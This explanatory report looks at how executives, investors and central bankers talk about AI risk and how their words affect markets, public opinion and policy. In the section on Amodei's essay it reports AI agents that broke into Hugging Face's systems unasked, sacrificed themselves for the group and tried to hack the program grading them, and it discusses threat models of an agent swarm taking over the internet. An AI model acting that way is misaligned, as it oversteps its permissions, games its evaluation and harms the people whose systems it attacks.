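# Elite and investor attitudes toward AI risk, and their effect on markets, the public and policy

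## Who speaks about AI risk, what they mean by it, and how a statement could have effects

"AI risk" is a loose term for the serious harms that people expect from artificial intelligence (AI). Some mean machines that escape human control, while others mean mass unemployment, a stock-market crash or criminals using AI as a weapon. Much of what the public hears about AI risk comes from elites, people such as company heads, large investors, central bankers, legislators and leading scientists, whose positions give their words unusual reach or weight. Economists, pollsters and political scientists study what these people believe, whether they mean what they say, and whether their words change share prices, public opinion or law.

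### The speakers

The best-known warnings come from the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, urged the whole industry to slow the rate at which it improves its systems so that safety work could keep up. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk of xAI pointed to his 2014 post saying that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *How important is AI to the stock market?* (ABC News, 2026) quoted all three. They know things about their systems that outsiders do not, and they also have a great deal of money at stake. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion by the Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2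 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Investors and bankers mostly talk about AI risk as a question of returns. Three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital backed Anthropic early, told a conference that the shares were one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. He also said his firm had cut its holdings in AI infrastructure, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors have reason to praise companies they own and criticize those they have sold, so listeners need to know what a speaker holds or has sold.

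Central bankers are responsible for keeping banks and markets working under strain. Those who speak most about AI are Michael Barr and Michelle Bowman, governors of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), and Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England. They have wide powers over banks and very little over AI laboratories. In The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, Bailey accepts that formal regulation may come in time but wants testing and understanding first.

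Legislators and officials decide whether a warning becomes a rule. Some critics in the US Congress responded to the September warnings by proposing a "kill switch" to shut off rogue AI and a federal watchdog to vet models. President Donald Trump, who would normally have to sign any such law, has called fears of AI a "hoax".

The scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research that underlies present-day AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could end in human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are overblown. Researchers inside the companies speak up less often. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he spoke of his fear of catastrophe and claimed that some people in the industry share it but voice it more cautiously in public, as Nairametrics reported in *Anthropic CEO warns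 AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026). If he is right, public statements understate the worry among employees.

### Who pays for AI, and why the stock market depends on it

Building frontier models has cost developers more than their customers have paid them, and other technology companies have covered much of the difference. At the end of 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, with Nvidia and SoftBank among the others, while Amazon and Google were Anthropic's main backers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025).

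A company can also raise money from the public through an initial public offering, in which it sells shares to anyone on a stock exchange for the first time. Until then, only founders, employees and invited investors own it. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 was the largest in history. Together with a private sale of shares, it raised more than $107 billion. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips, rent out computing power or both.

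That list shows a pattern that worries the Fed, which financiers call circular financing. Chipmakers and cloud companies invest in smaller AI firms, which spend the money on chips or computing capacity from the same investors. This makes demand look stronger than it would with outside customers alone.

Debt pays for a growing part of the rest. By October 2026 borrowing tied to data centres and other advanced computing had reached $680 billion, about five times the figure for the whole of 2023, as Schroeder reported in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026). The biggest companies also have commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Guarantees and contract commitments at seven of them passed $2 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, and leases that had yet to start came to nearly $1 trillion more, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk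 as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). The same article reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and the vehicles that finance computing.

A change of mind about AI would therefore affect many people. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to a Bank of England estimate reported in Dagens PS' *Centralbankschefens AI-varning*. *All chips in!*, a 2025 Bank of England staff post, put the share at roughly 44%. These figures depend heavily on which companies count as AI companies, but the share has clearly risen. Many people hold these shares without having chosen them, because index funds buy whatever an index contains. The analytics firm Intropic expected index funds to buy up to 30% of the shares in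 Anthropic's offering by the end of the year.

AI does not fully explain the high valuations of American shares. The Bank of England (2026) found that even without the 30 largest AI-related stocks, American shares looked expensive relative to earnings, with valuations at around their highest level since 2007.

### Four meanings of "AI risk"

People use "AI risk" to mean at least four things: catastrophe, including loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system; misuse by people with bad intentions; job loss; and financial loss, where investors have put in more than AI will earn back.

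Amodei's main fear in the September essay is loss of control, prompted by an incident in July 2026. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

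The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also uses the word "frontier". Its section headed "Frontier AI" discusses cyberattacks and whether banks could keep operating through them, which is largely a concern about misuse. Bailey expresses the same concern in KBC's *AI boom could trigger market shocks, Bank of England boss warns*, where he says AI that finds software flaws could be "a very powerful weapon" in the wrong hands.

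Barr covered the remaining meanings of AI risk within a single week. At Yale on 12 November 2026, he told his audience to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions in the labor market", though he added that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far (Asianet Newsable, *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*, 2026). Four days later, he argued that investors could lose heavily even if AI transforms the economy, because the returns might come later than they expect, according to passages reproduced in Richter's *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (2026). He also discussed AI traders that all sell at once, AI agents that speed up bank runs, and rogue agents that attack the financial system that day, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

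These meanings can involve opposite fears, which is the main reason to keep them apart. An investor who fears a bust is usually afraid that AI will earn too little or too late, while someone who fears loss of control is afraid that it will become too capable too soon. Barr treated two of the dangers as alternatives in February 2026, when he asked policymakers to prepare for either a bust with heavy losses to investors or adoption so rapid that it upsets employment, National Mortgage News reported. The meanings can also overlap, since a rogue agent that broke a payment system would cause financial losses. In a Fed survey that autumn, 87% of the 23 people named AI as a risk to the financial system, but their answers included cyberattacks, complicated debt and weak earnings, so the figure doesn't measure how many bankers fear losing control of AI.

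### How a statement could have effects

A warning may tell people something they did not know. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Outsiders cannot see this directly, so they learn something when the head of a laboratory reports it, provided they believe him. It is less clear how an investor should respond, because a product that improves faster than expected may be both more dangerous and more valuable. A sincere warning could therefore raise a share price. Information also becomes less accurate as it is passed on. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, for example, described the attack on Hugging Face as a "joint project" between the two companies in which an agent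 misbehaved.

A statement can also change minds without giving people new information. Few people can judge whether a swarm of AI agents could seize the internet, but most have a view on whether they trust Amodei, Musk or Trump. Political scientists call a known figure's position an elite cue when people use it as a shortcut to their own. Cues from rival figures can cancel out or split the public along existing lines, so a warning might make one group more worried and another more certain that AI risk is a hoax.

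A warning can also have effects by changing expectations of regulation and spending, even if no one believes it. Suppose investors value a company at $100 if Congress leaves it alone and $70 under a strict law, and think the law has a 10% chance. They will pay about $97. If a speech persuades them that the chance is now 20%, they will pay about $94, roughly 3% less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed "speed limits" in law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which investors could include in this kind of calculation. The effect can also be positive if investors think a rule would burden the speaker's rivals more than the speaker. Spending can respond to public attitudes as well. In November 2026 Bailey listed weaker public trust among the things that could turn AI investment into a threat to financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says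 AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

Finally, statements stay on the record, and other people can use them against the speaker. In his second essay, Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and makes a promise of sorts that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A plaintiff, journalist or senator who later found evidence that Anthropic's leaders had come to believe differently could quote that sentence against them. His forecast about the internet has a date, so critics can check that too. Companies with outside shareholders face a greater risk, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, warns that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it, as The Paypers noted in *Anthropic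 raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of a statement

Warnings usually follow some other event, which may have effects of its own. The September essay, for example, appeared only days after Coxon resigned, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had also just begun to release a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and there was a war in the Middle East, with high energy prices. Mint's *Fed’s Bowman Warns of Stock Correction If AI Bets Don’t Pan Out* mentions that the Fed raised interest rates that month for the first time since 2023. If AI shares fell that September, any of these could have been a cause.

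Interest rates reliably move share prices. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and its yield is the annual return it offers at its current price. A bond that will pay $105 in a year yields 5% at a price of $100 and about 7.1% at $98, so the yield rises when the price falls. The real interest rate is what remains after inflation, so a 5% yield with prices rising at 3% leaves about 2%. When yields on safe bonds rise, investors will pay less for a share whose profits lie years ahead, and a company that borrows to build data centres pays more interest. Both effects hurt AI companies, and neither depends on a warning about AI. The influence can also run the other way, since the Bank of England thinks a change in expectations about AI could move the market for government bonds.

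The standard tool for isolating one cause among several is the event study, which compares an asset's return around a dated event with the return expected without it. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the whole market. On the day after a warning, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 4%. The market's fall accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the drop. The remaining 2.5 points are the abnormal return, which the researcher attributes to the warning.

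The method works well when only one piece of news affected the company that day. Amodei published on a Saturday, and American markets did not open until Monday, after Altman and Musk had endorsed him. A price change that Monday cannot show whether investors were reacting to his argument, to the unusual agreement among rivals, or to other weekend news.

Measuring the effect of a warning is also harder in a market where AI companies are half the index. If a warning lowers every AI share by 4% and leaves all others unchanged, the index falls 2%. An AI share that normally moves one for one with the market will then show an abnormal return of only −2%, half the true effect, and unaffected companies will appear to have gained 2%. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a benchmark without AI companies, but it will be a worse guide to what the shares would otherwise have done.

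The effect of a statement is harder still to identify when valuations change slowly. In early October 2026 prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and then to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 6.4% on 5 November. A week later the head of Nvidia resigned over a personal scandal. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) notes that investors were also expecting a tougher Congress after the midterm elections. Amodei's call to slow down was public the whole time. It may have lowered or raised the price, but we can't tell which from the sequence of valuations.

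Effects on public opinion and law are harder to isolate than effects on markets because there is no daily price to examine. Voters in the midterms had heard the doomsday warnings, but data centres were also going up near their homes, which could have influenced them too. To study opinion, researchers can run experiments that show a warning to a randomly chosen group and not to others. This rules out other news as the explanation, but people don't see the warning in the setting where they normally would. To study laws, researchers mostly use process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step from drafts, letters, testimony and interviews. The results depend on what the participants wrote down and how honestly they remember it.

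## Public statements by executives and financiers, and whether they are sincere

Listeners learn little from a warning unless the speaker means it. Many critics of the AI companies claim that executives warn of catastrophe to make their products look powerful or to keep rivals out. Judging that claim requires knowing when each person spoke and what they had to sell at the time.

| Date | Who | What they said | What they had to sell |
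|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Elon Musk | AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons | Cars and rockets, but no AI company of his own |
| March 2023 | Musk and many researchers, in an open letter | Laboratories should stop training stronger models for at least six months | Musk was setting up xAI |
| 30 May 2023 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and leading scientists | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | The three executives ran leading laboratories |
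| May 2025 | Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | Claude, increasingly to businesses |
| January 2026 | Amodei | There is a "real danger" of damage on the scale of a civilisation | Claude, to businesses worldwide |
| July 2026 | 1,171 employees of frontier developers | Governments need tools for slowing automated AI research | They work for the companies concerned |
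| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | The industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models | Claude, and soon shares in Anthropic |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Congress should limit the speed of recursive self-improvement | Claude, and shares that had just begun trading |

The two letters of 2023 came ten weeks apart. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the first. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk signed it (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*), but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, did not.

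All three did sign the second, from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Its single 22-word sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It asked nobody to stop anything, so a signature shows what someone was willing to say in public but very little about what they would give up.

The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) falls somewhere between the two. Its signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support international work on the means of slowing down. They did not ask their own employers to slow down, explaining that each company and each country is under heavy pressure not to do so alone.

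Amodei's 2025 remark about jobs is the easiest of these to read as advertising, because a warning that software will soon do new graduates' work also appeals to employers, who are the customers. His January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, was about much larger dangers, though Quartz wrote that it also read as a "positioning statement".

### What Amodei argued in September 2026

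In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei bases his case on the speed-up he attributes to recursive self-improvement and on the July attack on Hugging Face. He stresses that the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He concedes that the attack did little damage, but if AI abilities are growing as fast as he thinks, a far more capable swarm with the same faults may be only 6–12 months away.

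The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the faults stay as they are while the abilities grow. Alignment, the work of making a system reliably do what its developers intend, might improve in the meantime, especially after an incident that embarrassed the whole industry. Amodei answers that it will improve enough only if developers give it time.

His forecast is also hard to check, even though it gives dates. He wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of this between roughly March and September 2027, so the internet still working in October 2027 would not prove him wrong. Tests of what new models can do against well-defended networks would be better evidence.

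In 2023 he thought a pause "made little sense" because the models of the day could not deceive people effectively or act coherently in the world. He writes that trying to fix their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks extra time would now be useful, and that even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wants companies to take enough time over safeguards for outsiders to confirm that they work, but he is not asking them to stop training models.

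In the first of the plan's three steps, each frontier developer would admit a permanent team of outside evaluators, with access like that of employees, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step at once. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

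Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, so he wants the US government to consider waivers.

Amodei's last step is an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he pairs it with restrictions on the export of advanced chips and better protection against the theft of models. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", which would give them room to slow down. The two aims conflict, because the Chinese government has little reason to join an agreement that would fix its companies in second place. Amodei himself calls a worldwide pause unlikely.

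The 30 November sequel outlined a law based on the plan. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

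### Who agreed, and with what

Altman wrote on the day of the essay that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and later reshared a 2023 post of his as proof that he had been "sounding the alarm" for a long time, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic is a large customer of Musk's data centres, so he gains from its growth as well as competing with it. Hassabis thought that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that he tied it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body.

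These men agreed on much less than the headlines suggested. All of them could support outside evaluators, as could Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who opposed the other proposals. Limits on speed, the measure that would actually slow companies down, got vaguer support. A day after his endorsement, Altman wrote that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and, in the same post, called for AI's benefits to spread faster.

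Zuckerberg argued that each laboratory has its own reasons to be careful, since customers will not use agents that ignore their instructions and courts will hold companies liable for harm. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all the competing AI companies, called safety an engineering problem that needed neither new rules nor a slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

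One large company outside an agreement may be enough to break it. By mid-October Meta's models had reached the frontier, and Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, concluded that this ended any hope of pacing the frontier. The security executive Pankit Desai doubted from the start that companies would stop improving their models, whatever they said, because they were under commercial pressure and feared that China would go ahead. Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, quotes him along with Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, who thinks that people who hope to control the speed are "just deluding themselves".

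Others objected that Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, answered the November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

### What financiers have said

Financiers have less to gain from frightening people about AI than its makers do, though few of them have no stake in the matter. Warren Buffett, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway for six decades, told its shareholders in May 2024 that AI reminded him of nuclear weapons, and described it as a genie already partly out of the bottle. He admitted that he knew nothing about the technology. He had been shaken by a faked video of himself and expected fraud to be a growth industry, so his comparison was mostly about what this report calls misuse.

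The hedge-fund manager Paul Tudor Jones said on CNBC in May 2025 that leading AI developers at a private conference had taken seriously a 10% chance of AI killing half of humanity within 20 years. He was passing on what developers had told him, so his remark should not count as a second opinion. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase wrote to his shareholders in April 2024 that AI might matter as much as the printing press or the steam engine. He mentioned criminals who use AI to break into companies, but he wrote far more about opportunities.

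The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked the warnings in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol in the United States. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted to be rid of legal competition. Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. He cast as bootleggers the executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. His own firm invests in start-ups that such regulation would burden, so he had money at stake as well.

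Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American housing crash of 2008, called the appeals for a slowdown "self-serving" the weekend that Amodei published. Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;* lists his four reasons. First, chatbots will never become artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board), so there is nothing to slow down. Second, competitors are catching up, and a slowdown favours whoever is ahead. Third, companies about to sell shares need hype, and saying "we are so powerful that we could be dangerous" creates it. Fourth, if companies cannot avoid a slowdown, they look better presenting it as a choice. HK01's *「大空頭」炮轟AI巨頭！嘴上喊人類存亡 心裏是估值算盤* reports that he also dismissed the whole campaign as hype and self-promotion.

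Burry had raised his doubts earlier in Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, where he debated Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about whether investors were wasting their money on AI infrastructure. In November 2025 his fund had also disclosed options that would pay out if shares in Nvidia and the software company Palantir fell.

### The marketing reading at its strongest

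The argument that Amodei's and Altman's warnings about AI risk are marketing is weakest when it claims they are lying. That is hard to prove, and critics don't need to prove it. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists sincerely support Prohibition and the bootleggers profit from it, but one person could both believe the warnings and profit from them.

The stronger version of the argument is about incentives. A warning about a model's power is also a claim about its quality, and the people who make it face few penalties if nothing happens. Any slowdown would preserve the existing order of companies, with Anthropic in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing, and that it was preparing to sell shares while advertising a market worth $30 trillion. Safety rules cost a start-up roughly as much as a giant, which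 can more easily afford them. The antitrust waivers would also let the leading companies agree on how fast to compete, and in most industries prosecutors look for that kind of agreement. The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, because a founder who sincerely believed in the danger would find investors and lawmakers unusually receptive to beliefs that suited them.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, and concludes that companies under such pressure should not regulate themselves. His conclusion does not depend on Amodei's motives.

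Burry's first reason supports his conclusion much less than he wants it to. If chatbots never learn to reason, Amodei would be wrong about the danger, but he could still be sincere.

### Warnings made before there was a product

Musk, Altman and Amodei were concerned about AI's dangers before any of them ran a company that sold AI, so their concern did not begin as a sales pitch. Musk was worrying in public in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei recalls in his second essay that he was working on the risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, an article about Burry's charge, acknowledges that Anthropic had been issuing such warnings for years.

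This test does distinguish sincere fear from marketing, since people rarely spend years advertising something they do not yet have. It does not show whether executives' views on the remedy are sincere. In 2023, when Amodei saw no point in slowing down, Anthropic was behind OpenAI. By the time he changed his mind, Anthropic had overtaken it. He attributes his change of mind to changes in the models, while a cynic would attribute it to Anthropic's new lead. Both changes happened, so the timing does not settle which explanation is right.

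Fear of AI has also been commercially useful from the beginning, because a reputation for caution has helped Anthropic hire. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He presents this as a way to spread good behaviour, which he calls the "race to the top".

### Warnings that cost the speaker money

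A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would not have made it. Anthropic's clearest candidate is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; if the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

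That is a real sacrifice, but it does not settle whether the alarm is sincere. Better protection against theft would benefit any company whose main asset is a file that someone could copy. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company's security work had already found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, which any owner would want to fix. Outsiders also cannot tell when training would otherwise have started. The strongest reason for doubt is that Meta delayed Muse for several months while its chief executive rejected an industry slowdown. If a company that doesn't share Amodei's alarm makes a similar sacrifice, the sacrifice is weak evidence of alarm.

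Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei suggested the law require. Someone who feared both the danger and losing the race might volunteer a short wait and ask the government to require a longer one of everyone, but so might someone who wanted credit for a gesture.

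Altman put off OpenAI's share offering, saying the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". This doesn't settle whether he was sincere, because nobody knows what price OpenAI would have got. The delay may have cost the company money, but Burry argued that a company that could not sell its shares well would give the same reason.

Companies that admit outside evaluators take a different kind of risk, since the evaluators might publish something embarrassing. Anthropic and OpenAI had first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In October Anthropic let in six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. It gave up any veto over their findings but kept the right to remove narrowly defined secrets, and METR may object to those removals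 in public. The evaluators cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to be accountable without publishing secrets.

An earlier, separate METR project shows how much "secrets" can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the material was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Both reasons may be true, but readers can't tell whether a cut was made to protect profits or the public. Still, METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the cuts, and a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to have invited that.

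### Warnings joined to faster development

METR's main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Part of the study took place while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic kept announcing stronger models after the essay. Musk similarly set up xAI in the same month that he signed the call for a pause.

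Hypocrisy is the obvious explanation for this behavior, and the marketing reading predicts it, but a frightened person who believes that rivals will race ahead regardless would behave the same way. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race" in which stopping only hands the work to less careful people. Amodei adds that his "race to the top" works better if Anthropic is in front. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger more seriously than Amodei does, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing, Anthropic also pushes others to race, and that a company can set an example from second place.

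So faster development alone does not show which of the two readings is right. It would help to know what the companies would do without the excuse of competition, for instance whether Anthropic would support a strict law that bound every competitor or quietly work to soften it. As an easier test, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. Amodei's public objection relies on the worry that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which such a pause would remove. If he still said no, listeners would learn that he thinks the benefits of going on outweigh the danger even without a race.

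### What they say in private

If the warnings were mainly marketing, people inside the companies should be calmer in private than in public. What has leaked so far, including Coxon's claim about his colleagues, suggests the opposite. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, a much blunter estimate than anything in Amodei's September essay. Amodei had complained in January that some of the people who warn of extinction sound religious, which plainly annoyed Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. An executive who used fear as marketing would have had little reason to distance himself from the people most worried about AI.

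This is the most useful of the tests, but there is still little evidence for it. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of their colleagues, and Hubinger speaks only for himself. Executives' messages to one another would be much better evidence, but outsiders will probably see them only if a court or a congressional committee demands them.

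## Surveys of investors, executives and policymakers

A survey can reach beyond the few people who leak or resign. Everyone in the group gets the same questions, and the answers are usually anonymous, so worried people can speak without risking their jobs. But the choice of group, the questions and the funding can each affect the result.

### The Federal Reserve's market contacts

In the Fed's autumn 2026 survey, 87% of the contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Both samples were small. New York Fed staff questioned 23 people at brokers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms in September and October, and 20 in March and April, according to Infobae's *Casi nueve de cada diez consultados por la Reserva Federal* (2026). The number who named AI therefore rose from 10 to 20.

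Federal Reserve staff conduct the survey twice a year, and the share of respondents citing AI had been rising for some time. Schroeder reported 30% for autumn 2025, and the trading platform LongPort gave 9% for the previous round. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* of November 2025 gives the number of respondents in both rounds, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

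| Round | People asked | People who named AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| Spring 2026 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Autumn 2026 | 23 | 20 | 87% |

Each person in the last round counts for 4.3 percentage points, so if three of the 20 had talked about something else, the headline figure would have been 74%.

Even so, chance alone is a poor explanation for the rise. If the 43 answers from the two rounds of 2026, 30 of which named AI, were randomly split into groups of 20 and 23, the groups would differ by as much as the real ones did only about 2% of the time. This calculation is rough, because the staff consult these contacts for market intelligence and did not pick them at random, and some may have answered both times.

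According to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* of May 2026, staff asked contacts from spring 2025 to spring 2026 which shocks in the next 12 to 18 months would, if they happened, have the "greatest negative impact on the functioning of the U.S. financial system". The question didn't mention AI, so contacts who brought it up did so unprompted. But it concerned how bad a shock would be, not how likely it was, so a fund manager could name an AI crash whether they put its chance at 5% or 60%.

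The contacts don't seem to follow the wording very closely either. In spring 2026 they thought a successful cyberattack would have the most severe consequences, yet only 20% of them listed one, by Mint's figures. Perhaps people name whatever is on their minds, in which case the 87% largely measures attention, which alarming news and public warnings would change. The contacts answered after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, and in the weeks around Amodei's call for a slowdown. Borrowing for data centres was also growing, and the survey cannot separate these causes. Neither the upheaval at Nvidia nor the midterm elections can explain the result, since Schroeder notes that the contacts answered before both.

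The financiers also changed what they meant by AI risk. In autumn 2025 they mainly worried that investors would lose their enthusiasm for AI shares. By the following spring they also worried about jobs and about companies borrowing to build data centres. By autumn 2026 they had added cyberattacks. Infobae reports that they meant attacks by hostile states and also damage by advanced AI models themselves, which is the closest these financiers came to talking about loss of control.

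### National security practitioners

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked directly about loss of control. They surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asking more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these people, 87% were serving or former US government employees, with a median of ten years in government. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the project.

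The median expert surveyed put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. Opinions varied widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreported the median estimate as the share of experts who expected this outcome, with the claim that "33% expected that scenario to occur".

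The typical respondent saw one chance in three that people would lose control of AI within a decade, a scenario the press release describes as one in which they have no way to regain it. Yet 40% of respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050, which IST defined as one that kills at least 10 million people. The other 60% must have given a lower chance or said they didn't know. Perhaps most respondents think that AI outside human control would rarely kill that many people. Or they may never have compared the two answers, since few people keep their probabilities consistent through a questionnaire that takes 30 to 50 minutes.

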